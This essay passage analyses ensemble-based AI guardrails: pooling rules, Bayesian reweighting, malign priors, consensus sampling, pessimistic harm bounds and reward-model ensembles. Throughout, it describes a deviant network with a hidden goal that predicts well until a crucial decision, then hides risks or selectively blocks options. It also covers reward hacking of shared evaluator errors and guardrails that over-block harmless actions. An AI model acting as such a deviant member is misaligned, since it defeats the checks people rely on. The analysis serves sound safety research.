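Designers of Scientist AI face a further limit on how much they can vary the data. Two networks trained on different records have different target posteriors, as with the warm-tank trial, so they could disagree without either being wrong. Designers can still vary the architecture, training method, software and choice of practice questions without changing the target. They could also have different language models rewrite the text, if all the versions recorded the same facts.

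Suppose five teams do all this, and each team's method has a 1 percent chance of being flawed. If the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all five networks were dangerous would be about 3 in a trillion. But suppose a tenth of each team's risk comes from a cause all five share, such as a pattern in the human text they all use. Then there is a 0.1 percent chance that every method is flawed, and the chance that all five networks are dangerous is about $0.001\times0.5^5$, or 3 in 100,000. That is ten times lower than with a single method, but ten million times higher than if the flaws were unrelated. Each further team would only halve the risk, whereas removing the pattern from the text would protect every team.

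## How far one deviant network can move a combined prediction

Training several networks by different methods protects a town only if the rule for combining their outputs keeps one dangerous network from overriding the rest. Three common rules differ greatly in how well they do this: averaging the networks' probabilities, averaging their log-odds, and giving more weight to networks that have predicted well.

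### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The linear pool is the ordinary average of $k$ probabilities:

$$\bar p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k p_i$$

Each probability is between 0 and 1, so changing one of $k$ networks moves the average by at most $1/k$. That can be enough to change a close decision. If nine guardrail networks estimate a 5.4 percent chance of harm and a tenth outputs 0, the average is 4.86 percent, and a guardrail with a 5 percent limit allows the action.

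Large risks are much harder to hide. The tenth network can lower the average of the other nine by at most a tenth, so it can get an action approved only if that average is below about 5.6 percent. Even nine deviant networks out of ten couldn't hide a 90 percent risk if the remaining network reported it, because the average would still be at least 9 percent. A false alarm is easier to cause. If nine networks output 0.1 percent and one outputs 100 percent, the average is 10.1 percent, and the guardrail blocks a harmless action.

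The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\bar p)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathrm{logit}(p_i)$$

Logarithmic pooling behaves much like a geometric mean, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) points out. It combines probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5 into about 0.03, while their ordinary average is 0.25.

Log-odds have no lower limit, so one network can pull the logarithmic pool's result arbitrarily close to 0. If nine networks output 0.9 and one outputs $10^{-12}$, the pool gives about 0.31. An output of $4\times10^{-22}$ from the deviant network would bring the result below 0.05, and an output of exactly 0 would make it 0. Designers can limit this effect by treating every output below 0.001 as 0.001, which raises the result in this example to 0.78.

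The median, the middle value of the sorted outputs, resists one deviant network better than either average does. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) shows that a related rule, the truncated mean, is optimal for absolute error in a setting where some experts report dishonestly. It also finds that even the optimal rule is vulnerable to such experts in more general settings.

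The lone network may also be the only one that is right. The last row of this table shows the warm-water question when nine of ten networks have missed the theory that the chemical turns toxic:

| Outputs of ten networks | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90%, one at $10^{-12}$ | 81% | 31% | 90% |
| Nine at 5.4%, one at 0 | 4.86% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Nine at 0.2%, one at 44% | 4.6% | 0.36% | 0.2% |

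Under the town's 1 percent limit, only the linear pool would stop it from using the disinfectant in the last case. The median protects against one bad network by ignoring a lone outlier, but it does so even when the outlier is right. Taking the maximum would preserve the warning, but would also let any one network block any proposal.

### Averaging before or after new evidence

Suppose two networks give the toxic theory probabilities of 50 and 10 percent. The town then runs its warm-tank trial and finds no harm, a result about ten times as probable if the theory is false. If the town averages the two probabilities before applying Bayes' rule, the result falls from 30 to 4.1 percent. If it updates each probability first, it gets 9.1 and 1.1 percent, which average 5.1 percent. A town that tolerates at most a 5 percent chance that the theory is true would go ahead only if it averaged first.

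The results differ because the trial is also evidence about the networks. The second network had implied a 91 percent chance of a harmless trial, and the first only 55 percent. Applying Bayes' rule to the average raises the second network's share from 50 to 62 percent, whereas updating the networks separately and then taking a plain average keeps the shares equal.

The logarithmic pool gives 3.2 percent in either order. The trial subtracts 2.3 from each network's log-odds, so it subtracts 2.3 from their average too. Statisticians call this independence from order external Bayesianity. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Madansky with the axiom, and Genest, McConway and Schervish with using it to characterize pooling rules. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that, within a broad class of rules, only logarithmic pools whose weights sum to one satisfy the axiom.

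The logarithmic pool can give an event different probabilities depending on whether the outcomes that make it up are added before or after pooling. Suppose two networks both estimate an 8 percent chance of harm. One gives 7.5 percent to poisoning and 0.5 percent to burns, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling their estimates of total harm gives 8 percent. Pooling poisoning, burns and no harm as three separate outcomes, then adding the two harms, gives only about 4 percent, because the networks disagree about which harm is likely. The linear pool gives 8 percent both ways.

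*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that no formula can avoid both inconsistencies. It also cites statisticians who don't consider them a serious defect, because a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. A guardrail still has to use some order and some list of harms, and in these examples the choice determines whether it approves the action.

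### Weights that follow past success

A reweighted mixture treats the linear pool as a Bayesian prior and updates the members' weights as evidence arrives. If member $i$ starts with weight $w_i$ and gave probability $p_i(D)$ to the outcomes $D$ so far, its new weight is

$$w_i(D)=\frac{w_i\,p_i(D)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(D)}$$

The weight posterior in Bayesian deep learning follows the same rule, with weight settings as members.

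A small advantage in prediction can give one network nearly all the weight in a mixture. Suppose ten networks start with equal weights, and one has a logarithmic loss 0.01 nats lower than the others on each of 1,000 observations. This total advantage of 10 nats multiplies its odds by about 22,000 and raises its weight from 0.1 to 0.9996. If it then gives an action a 0.002 chance of harm while the others give it 0.9, the mixture outputs about 0.0024, compared with 0.81 for an equal-weight average.

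The 1,000 observations might all have been about the weather, so the network's advantage needn't have anything to do with judging harm.

The mixture can correct itself quickly once someone observes the harm. If the action poisons people and the poisoning is recorded, the deviant network's odds fall by a factor of 450, and the mixture's estimate of harm from the next such action rises to about 14 percent. If nobody traces the illness to the action, the weights don't change, and the guardrail will approve the next such action too.

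### What one sound member guarantees

Reweighting also comes with a guarantee that holds however badly the other members behave. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives it from a simple inequality. Let $\mu$ be a sound member with initial weight $w$, and let $\xi$ be the mixture. The probability that the mixture gives to any sequence of outcomes $D$ is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is $w\,\mu(D)$, so

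$$\xi(D)\ge w\,\mu(D)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \ln\frac{\mu(D)}{\xi(D)}\le\ln\frac1w$$

Averaging the second inequality over outcomes drawn from $\mu$ gives a limit on the total divergence. That total is a sum over individual predictions:

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_t\,\|\,\xi_t)\big]\le\ln\frac1w$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\xi_t$ are the two predictions of outcome $t$, given the earlier outcomes. The limit doesn't depend on the sequence's length, and the outcomes don't have to be independent.

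If $w$ is one in a million, the limit is 13.8 nats. An output of 0.01 where the sound member gives 0.9 uses up 3.8 nats, so the limit allows three such errors, on average, over the system's whole life. With five equally weighted networks, one of them sound, the limit is 1.6 nats. Hutter also cites a result that, for a related measure of distance, the total in a single run has less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding $\ln(1/w)$ by more than 10.

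The guarantee assumes that outcomes occur with the probabilities the sound member gives. This is a strong assumption for a network that outputs a target posterior, since even the exact posterior may differ from the true process. The inequality above gives a weaker guarantee without this assumption. On any sequence of outcomes, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds the sound member's by at most $\ln(1/w)$.

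Both versions require someone to observe the outcomes and feed them back to the mixture. With the chatbot that slowly harms its users' mental health, the guardrail might approve all 10,000 harmful steps before anyone recorded any harm, so the weights would not have changed. Nobody can observe what would have happened after the actions a guardrail blocks, either. The bound also limits the total error but not its timing. If a deviant member errs only on the most important decisions, a total error of three could mean three poisoned reservoirs.

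A trained network that only approximates the mixture loses much of this protection. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a network whose expected total loss is $\eta$ above that of the exact mixture. The extra error, averaged over all members by weight, is only about $\eta$. But if the correct member had weight $w$, the extra error can be of order $\eta/w$. They prove that this is the best possible general guarantee, up to a constant factor.

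In their proof, the network makes its errors in situations that almost never arise unless the low-weight member is right. If the mixture gives such a history a probability of one in a million, a network within 0.0001 nats of the exact mixture could make 26 errors of 3.8 nats each in that history. It would make all 26 if that history occurred.

Li and Teng's remedy is to train more on important but rare cases, as safety-query coverage does. If a family of environments makes up a share $\lambda$ of training, the extra term for that family, averaged over its members, falls to order $\eta/\lambda$. The extra training also changes the mixture that the network learns. A network trained on more toxic-chemical theories would give them more probability than the original prior did, which would make a guardrail too cautious rather than too permissive.

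### Malign hypotheses

The bound is weakest when the sound hypothesis starts with very little weight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that this could be a serious problem for the universal prior, which covers all computer programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Bengio's suggested prior over theories has the same form.

A short program can specify a universe with simple physical laws. If the program runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in that universe. They might work out that their physics is simple enough to give their universe substantial weight in somebody's universal prior, and that people elsewhere use such priors to make important decisions. They could then try to control whatever part of their universe the program outputs, so that it matches the data those people are observing. The program would gain weight with each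 correct prediction. The beings could then produce a false prediction at a crucial moment to serve their own goals. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument with further examples.

Such a program might outweigh an honest one. To predict the data from a camera on Earth, an honest program has to specify the laws of physics and then how to find that camera in the universe, which could take many bits. The beings can instead search for places where someone is using the prior to make an important decision. Discussing Michael Cohen's critique, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano adds that a civilization could use fewer resources by making the attempt with only 1 percent probability, which would reduce the program's weight by just 7 bits.

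If the malign program were 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it would start with 1,024 times the honest program's weight. If the honest program were 1,000 bits long, Hutter's bound would be about 693 nats, which would allow 182 errors of the kind above.

Cohen objects that the beings, however intelligent, could only guess which part of their universe the program outputs, because the output doesn't affect anything in that universe. Christiano replies that they could control many likely places at once, and that a particular camera on Earth is itself an unlikely place for a program to read from.

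Another dispute is about computation. A participant in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the beings would need to understand the predictor well enough to manipulate it while using less computing power than the predictor. Someone replies that the malign program must indeed use a more efficient algorithm, but that such differences in efficiency are common. Cole Wyeth used to think that if a correct reasoner takes the possibility of such a simulation seriously, people should too, so it isn't really an attack. Wyeth partly abandons that position in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

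No practical predictor runs every program, and Scientist AI's theories are networks of cause-and-effect statements, which seem unlikely to contain a civilization. But a simpler version of the problem requires only a member that has a hidden goal and predicts accurately until an important decision. While this member and a sound one make the same predictions, no evidence can change the ratio of their weights. If the deviant member starts with 1,000 times the sound member's weight, it will still have that ratio when it deviates.

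### Acting only when the leading models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a rule that doesn't let the heaviest model decide alone. Their system learns to imitate a person, called the demonstrator, and keeps a posterior over models of how that person chooses actions. It ranks the models by posterior weight and takes seriously every model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. For each action $a$, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives:

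$$p(a)=\min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{leading models}}\pi(a)$$

These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the system asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose a guardrail imitates a safety inspector, and three leading models give "approve" probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2. The lowest probability from any model is 0.2 for "approve" and 0.05 for "block". The guardrail takes each action with that lowest probability and asks the inspector the remaining 75 percent of the time. If the third model is the sound one, the other two can't raise the chance of unsupervised approval above 0.2, whatever their weights, and can only make the guardrail ask the inspector more often.

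This protection requires the true model to stay among the leading ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that it always does so with probability at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

where $w$ is the true model's prior weight. If $w$ is one in a million, setting $\alpha$ to one in a billion gives 99.9 percent. They also prove that questions become rare in the long run, by showing that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum. With two possible actions, however, the limit on that sum is about $5\times10^{34}$ for these values, so the theorem allows an astronomical number of questions first.

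A further theorem shows that events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, as long as the true model stays among the leading ones. For the same values, this bound is very weak, because it drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 100 billion zeros after the decimal point.

The rule did much better in a small simulation. The system started with about half a million possible models of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for demanding clients, and it had to imitate that agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The true model was one of the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. They also acknowledge that choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of the true model's prior weight.

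*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that generate text or images. Its algorithm draws an output from one of $k$ models, chosen at random. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give to it, divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections, it returns nothing. The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models.

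Suppose two of five models always write a program with a hidden flaw, and the other three do so one time in a billion. Picking a model at random and using its output gives a 40 percent chance of the flaw. With $s=3$ and $R=100$, consensus sampling reduces this to at most one in 10 million. But Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same output, in which case the algorithm mostly returns nothing. For a network that proposes theories, like Scientist AI's Explainer, the algorithm would also tend to reject a correct theory that only one model had found.

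The main obstacle to using the agreement rule with neural networks is that deep learning doesn't keep a ranked list of models. Training returns a single network, so its predictions can't be checked against those of a sound network that training could have found instead. Networks trained from different seeds could stand in for the leading models, but only if at least one of them is sound. One could also train a single network to output a request for help when several theories fit the data. That network would have to detect its own uncertainty, and a network with a hidden goal could withhold the request when it mattered.

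Requiring agreement between models from different developers can improve accuracy a lot when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four language models from different families. The panel was right 95.6 percent of the time when it answered every problem in a mathematics set. It was right 99.5 percent of the time on the 85 percent of problems where all four models agreed. Unanimous answers were right only 77 percent of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, because the models shared errors.

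## Taking the most pessimistic estimate of harm

A guardrail that approves an action only when every network rates it safe relies on the networks' highest estimate of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues argue for this caution by imagining a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One unknown member is right. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule that member. But the highest estimate of harm is at least as high as that member's, so if the highest estimate is below the limit, the true risk is too.

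Almost any action would be disastrous under some conceivable theory, so a system that used the most pessimistic estimate across all theories would block almost everything. The difficulty is deciding which theories to leave out without excluding the correct one.

### Bounds on the true risk

Let $h_\tau$ be the probability of harm that theory $\tau$ gives to a proposed action, and let $\tau^*$ be the true theory. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $P(\tau\mid D)\,h_\tau$, which makes it both plausible and alarming. They prove that, after enough data,

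$$h_{\tau^*}\le h_{\tilde\tau}$$

With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. If $\tilde\tau$ is a different theory, it has a lower posterior, but its product of posterior and estimated harm is at least as large, so its estimate of harm must be higher than the true theory's. We can't tell from the theorem how much data is enough.

An AI agent's data are not independent, because its early results affect what it tries next. In that case, the true theory may never reach the highest posterior. But with probability at least $1-\delta$, its posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. With the same probability, the following holds at all times and for every action:

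$$h_{\tau^*}\le\max_\tau\frac{P(\tau\mid D)\,h_\tau}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

This bound is often useless. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05. If a theory with a posterior of only 0.001 gives a 0.9 chance of harm, the bound is at least 1.8, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

A stronger version takes the highest estimate among the leading theories only. It ranks theories by posterior and selects them by the same rule as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitation system:

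$$\mathcal T_\alpha=\Big\{\tau:\;P(\tau\mid D)\ge\alpha\!\!\sum_{\tau'\text{ ranked at or above }\tau}\!\!P(\tau'\mid D)\Big\}$$

If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for every action,

$$h_{\tau^*}\le\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T_\alpha}h_\tau$$

Suppose three theories about the reservoir have posteriors of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and give the disinfectant a 0.05, 0.5 and 90 percent chance of poisoning someone. The average is 0.18 percent. If the true theory had a prior of 0.01, the stronger bound gives:

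| $\alpha$ | Theories in the set | Highest estimate | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First | 0.05% | None |
| 0.005 | First two | 0.5% | About 50% |
| 0.0005 | All three | 90% | About 95% |

With a 1 percent limit, a town that wanted 95 percent confidence would have to refuse the disinfectant because of a theory that is almost certainly false.

Finding the theories that predict harm is a separate problem. In his 2024 post, Bengio suggests sampling theories on the assumption that the action causes harm. In the example, this method would sample the third theory about 49 percent of the time, although its posterior is only 0.001. He also mentions a stricter approach, favored by his collaborator David Dalrymple, in which a network would construct a mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the set $\mathcal T_\alpha$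 is much harder than approximating the posterior.

All these bounds require the true theory to have some prior weight. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories with any weight are that it lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. Taking the more pessimistic of two wrong theories doesn't guarantee a bound on the true risk.

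The rule does help with one kind of ambiguity that data can't resolve. One theory might say that "harm" means someone was hurt, and a second that it means the records list someone as hurt. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change. With a small enough $\alpha$, both probably stay in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence for the second theory.

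### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a visible list of ten zeros and ones. Its average reward was the number of places where both its list and a hidden list had a one. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, each a separate theory, and the agent started with equal belief in all of them. It updated its beliefs after each noisy reward and favored the arms it expected to give high rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was about the average reward of a typical best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most likely to cause an explosion.

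They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns. One guardrail had access to the hidden list, one used the average over theories, one used the theory with the largest product, and one used the highest estimate in $\mathcal T_\alpha$. With a strict limit on the risk per action, the guardrail with the hidden list had almost no explosions. At a limit of 10 percent it had many, as expected, since 25 actions that each carry a 10 percent risk lead to an explosion 93 percent of the time.

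The results for the highest estimate depended mostly on $\alpha$. The guardrail rarely blocked anything when $\alpha$ was near 1, and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes a little better or worse. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as cautious as the one with a low $\alpha$.

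Each hidden list had a prior of 1/1,024, so 95 percent confidence would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. In a separate test with larger values of $\alpha$, the highest estimate matched or exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of those cases involved the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true risk of 50 percent, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk.

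### From theories to trained networks

Each network in an ensemble is already trained to average over the theories. In the three-theory example, five perfect networks would all output 0.18 percent, so their maximum would also be 0.18 percent. Taking the highest output therefore guards against errors in computing the average, but not against the possibility that an improbable theory is true.

A guardrail could combine the two kinds of caution by having every network estimate the probability of harm under each plausible theory and then taking the highest estimate. Scientist AI might be able to do this, since its theories are statements in ordinary language. The networks would still have to find the theory that predicts harm and rate it as plausible.

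For networks, assuming that one committee member is right means assuming that at least one network doesn't underestimate the target posterior. Training the same network from several seeds doesn't guarantee this, because the networks can all make the same error. If the target posterior is 45 percent and all five networks output 0.2 percent, the most pessimistic estimate is also 0.2 percent.

We can't detect a shared error from the outputs alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for panels of AI judges that score responses. If a response's true quality were higher and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. Likewise, outputs between 1 and 3 percent could come from a target of 2 percent with small separate errors, or from a target of 45 percent with one large shared error. Distinguishing the two requires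 outside evidence, such as problems with known answers.

Searching for a favorable score makes shared errors more costly. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates $K$ responses and picks the one with the highest average score. Apart from any constant offset, the average score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

in expectation, where $v$ measures the variability of the error in the judges' average. Suppose the judges' errors are normal, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. For 10,000 responses, the limit is 3.3 with five judges and still 3.0 with a hundred. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about training. As they average more reward models, the separate errors cancel, but the trained model converges on whatever bias the reward models share.

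Unlike the average, the maximum tends to rise as an ensemble grows. If the members' separate errors are normally distributed, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred is 2.5 above it. Adding networks therefore makes the rule more cautious even if the new networks add no information. Only by chance would this extra caution offset an underestimate that all the networks share.

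### Maximum, quantile or spread

Researchers have tried several pessimistic rules on reward models, where the cautious choice is a low reward instead of a high risk. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ones are versions of a single formula. For harm estimates $h_1,\dots,h_k$, it becomes

$$h_\beta=\beta\ln\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{h_i/\beta}\right)$$

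One way to derive the formula is to imagine an adversary who shifts weight toward the worst estimates, with a penalty of $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. When $\beta$ is very large, the weights stay almost equal and the result is close to the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean plus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

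Another option is an upper quantile, such as the second-highest of ten estimates. The rules treat a lone warning very differently:

| Rule | Nine at 0.2%, one at 44% | Nine at 44%, one at 0.2% | All ten at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.6% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Second-highest | 0.2% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Formula with $\beta=0.1$ | 22% | 43% | 0.2% |
| Average plus two standard deviations | 32% | 67% | 0.2% |
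| Maximum | 44% | 44% | 0.2% |

Taking the second-highest estimate, like taking the median, means ignoring a lone warning, whether or not it is correct. Rules based on the spread can give an estimate higher than any network's, as with the 67 percent above. In the first column, the mean plus the variance over $2\beta$ is just over 100 percent when $\beta$ is 0.01, although no network output more than 44 percent. The spread is also hard to measure with a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the estimated variance typically has a relative error of about 71 percent.

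*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes another method, which needs only one trained network. For a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, the method takes the lowest reward over a region of plausible weights around the trained ones. A guardrail could take the highest risk over such a region. But as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, this region, like a set of adapters on one frozen base, leaves out uncertainty about what the network learned in pretraining.

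### Reward-model ensembles

Training a language model against a reward model is a useful test of pessimism, because training pushes the language model toward outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, a quarter of which they deliberately flipped in some experiments. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and differing only in their fine-tuning seeds.

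In one test, Coste and colleagues had a language model generate up to 12,500 answers to each question and used the ensemble to pick the best. With the flipped labels, picking by the average score eventually lowered the true quality as the number of answers grew. This didn't happen when they ranked each answer by the lowest score any reward model gave it, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 75 percent with the flipped labels, and by about 30 percent without them.

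In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model removed it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and quality fell noticeably.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with preferences from real people. They pretrained five networks from different seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, to compare ensembles that shared a pretrained network with ensembles that didn't. A larger reward model scored the resulting summaries above those of the original model 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble of five that shared a pretrained network, and 90 percent with five pretrained from different seeds.

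Those figures come from averaging the scores. Taking the lowest score generally did worse than averaging, although it did slightly better on summaries with the smaller reward models. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum can do badly in a small or correlated ensemble because it discards all but one score.

The language model learned to exploit errors that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Its summaries doubled in length when it was rewarded for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues think training pushed the outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

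### The price of false alarms

Suppose each of ten networks wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless actions, and their false alarms are independent. If any network can block an action, the guardrail blocks

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%$$

of harmless actions. An AI agent that needs approval for 20 harmless steps in a row would finish about 67 percent of its tasks with one such network and less than 2 percent with ten, assuming that false alarms on different steps are also independent.

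The guardrail would block fewer harmless actions if the networks' false alarms were correlated. If all ten flagged the same ones, it would still block only 2 percent. But networks that raise the same false alarms may also miss the same dangers, and an ensemble is useful because its networks miss different ones.

Requiring two alarms instead of one lowers the rate of false blocks from 18 to 1.6 percent. If each network independently recognizes a dangerous action 30 percent of the time, this also lowers the chance of blocking it from 97 to 85 percent. If only one network can recognize the danger, the guardrail will almost always miss it. Another option is to put the action on hold after one alarm and use more computation or human review to check it. That works only if the reviewers can keep up with the false alarms and can recognize the danger that the one network detected.

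More data may not solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that harmless actions will cause harm. They call limiting this excess caution an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior to the agent. Demonstrations would count against theories that predict harm from the demonstrated actions, but they would provide less evidence about actions the mentor never tried.

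### When blocking is dangerous

Under the maximum rule, one network with a hidden goal can't get a dangerous action approved as long as another network outputs a high risk for it. But the deviant network can still block any action by outputting a high risk itself. Suppose a town asks five harmless companies for bids to repair its reservoir, and the deviant network outputs a high risk for all but the one that serves its hidden goal. The town then hires that company. Recording which network caused each block would help people notice the pattern, though a deviant network that rarely blocked actions would be hard to distinguish from a cautious one.

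The rule also relies on doing nothing being safe. Suppose bacteria have contaminated the reservoir. Three networks estimate the chance of serious illness at 1, 1 and 9 percent if the town uses the disinfectant, and all three estimate it at 6 percent if the town does nothing. A 5 percent limit on the highest estimate would block the disinfectant and leave people with the 6 percent risk, although the average estimate with the disinfectant is 3.7 percent.

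Bengio and colleagues (2026) compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, but they assume that withholding is the cautious choice. They say the threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding is itself risky. They call for a guardrail that controls actions to have a conservative fallback, which someone would have to choose in advance.

When the guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, it would have to compute the difference in risk for each network first and then take the highest difference. Taking the highest estimate for each option separately can hide an increase in risk that one network predicts. Suppose one network gives a 10 percent chance of harm if the system releases the answer and 1 percent if it doesn't, while another gives 2 and 10 percent. The highest estimate is 10 percent for both options, so releasing the answer appears to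 add no risk, even though it raises the log-odds of harm by 2.4 according to the first network.

But the second network's estimates imply that withholding the answer raises the log-odds by 1.7. If the guardrail applied the same caution to withholding the answer as to releasing it, it could reject both. In an emergency, a deviant network could get the only remedy rejected by exaggerating its danger. The town would then need another way to choose between two risky options, such as comparing the average estimate for each, and the deviant network would regain some of its power to get a dangerous action approved.
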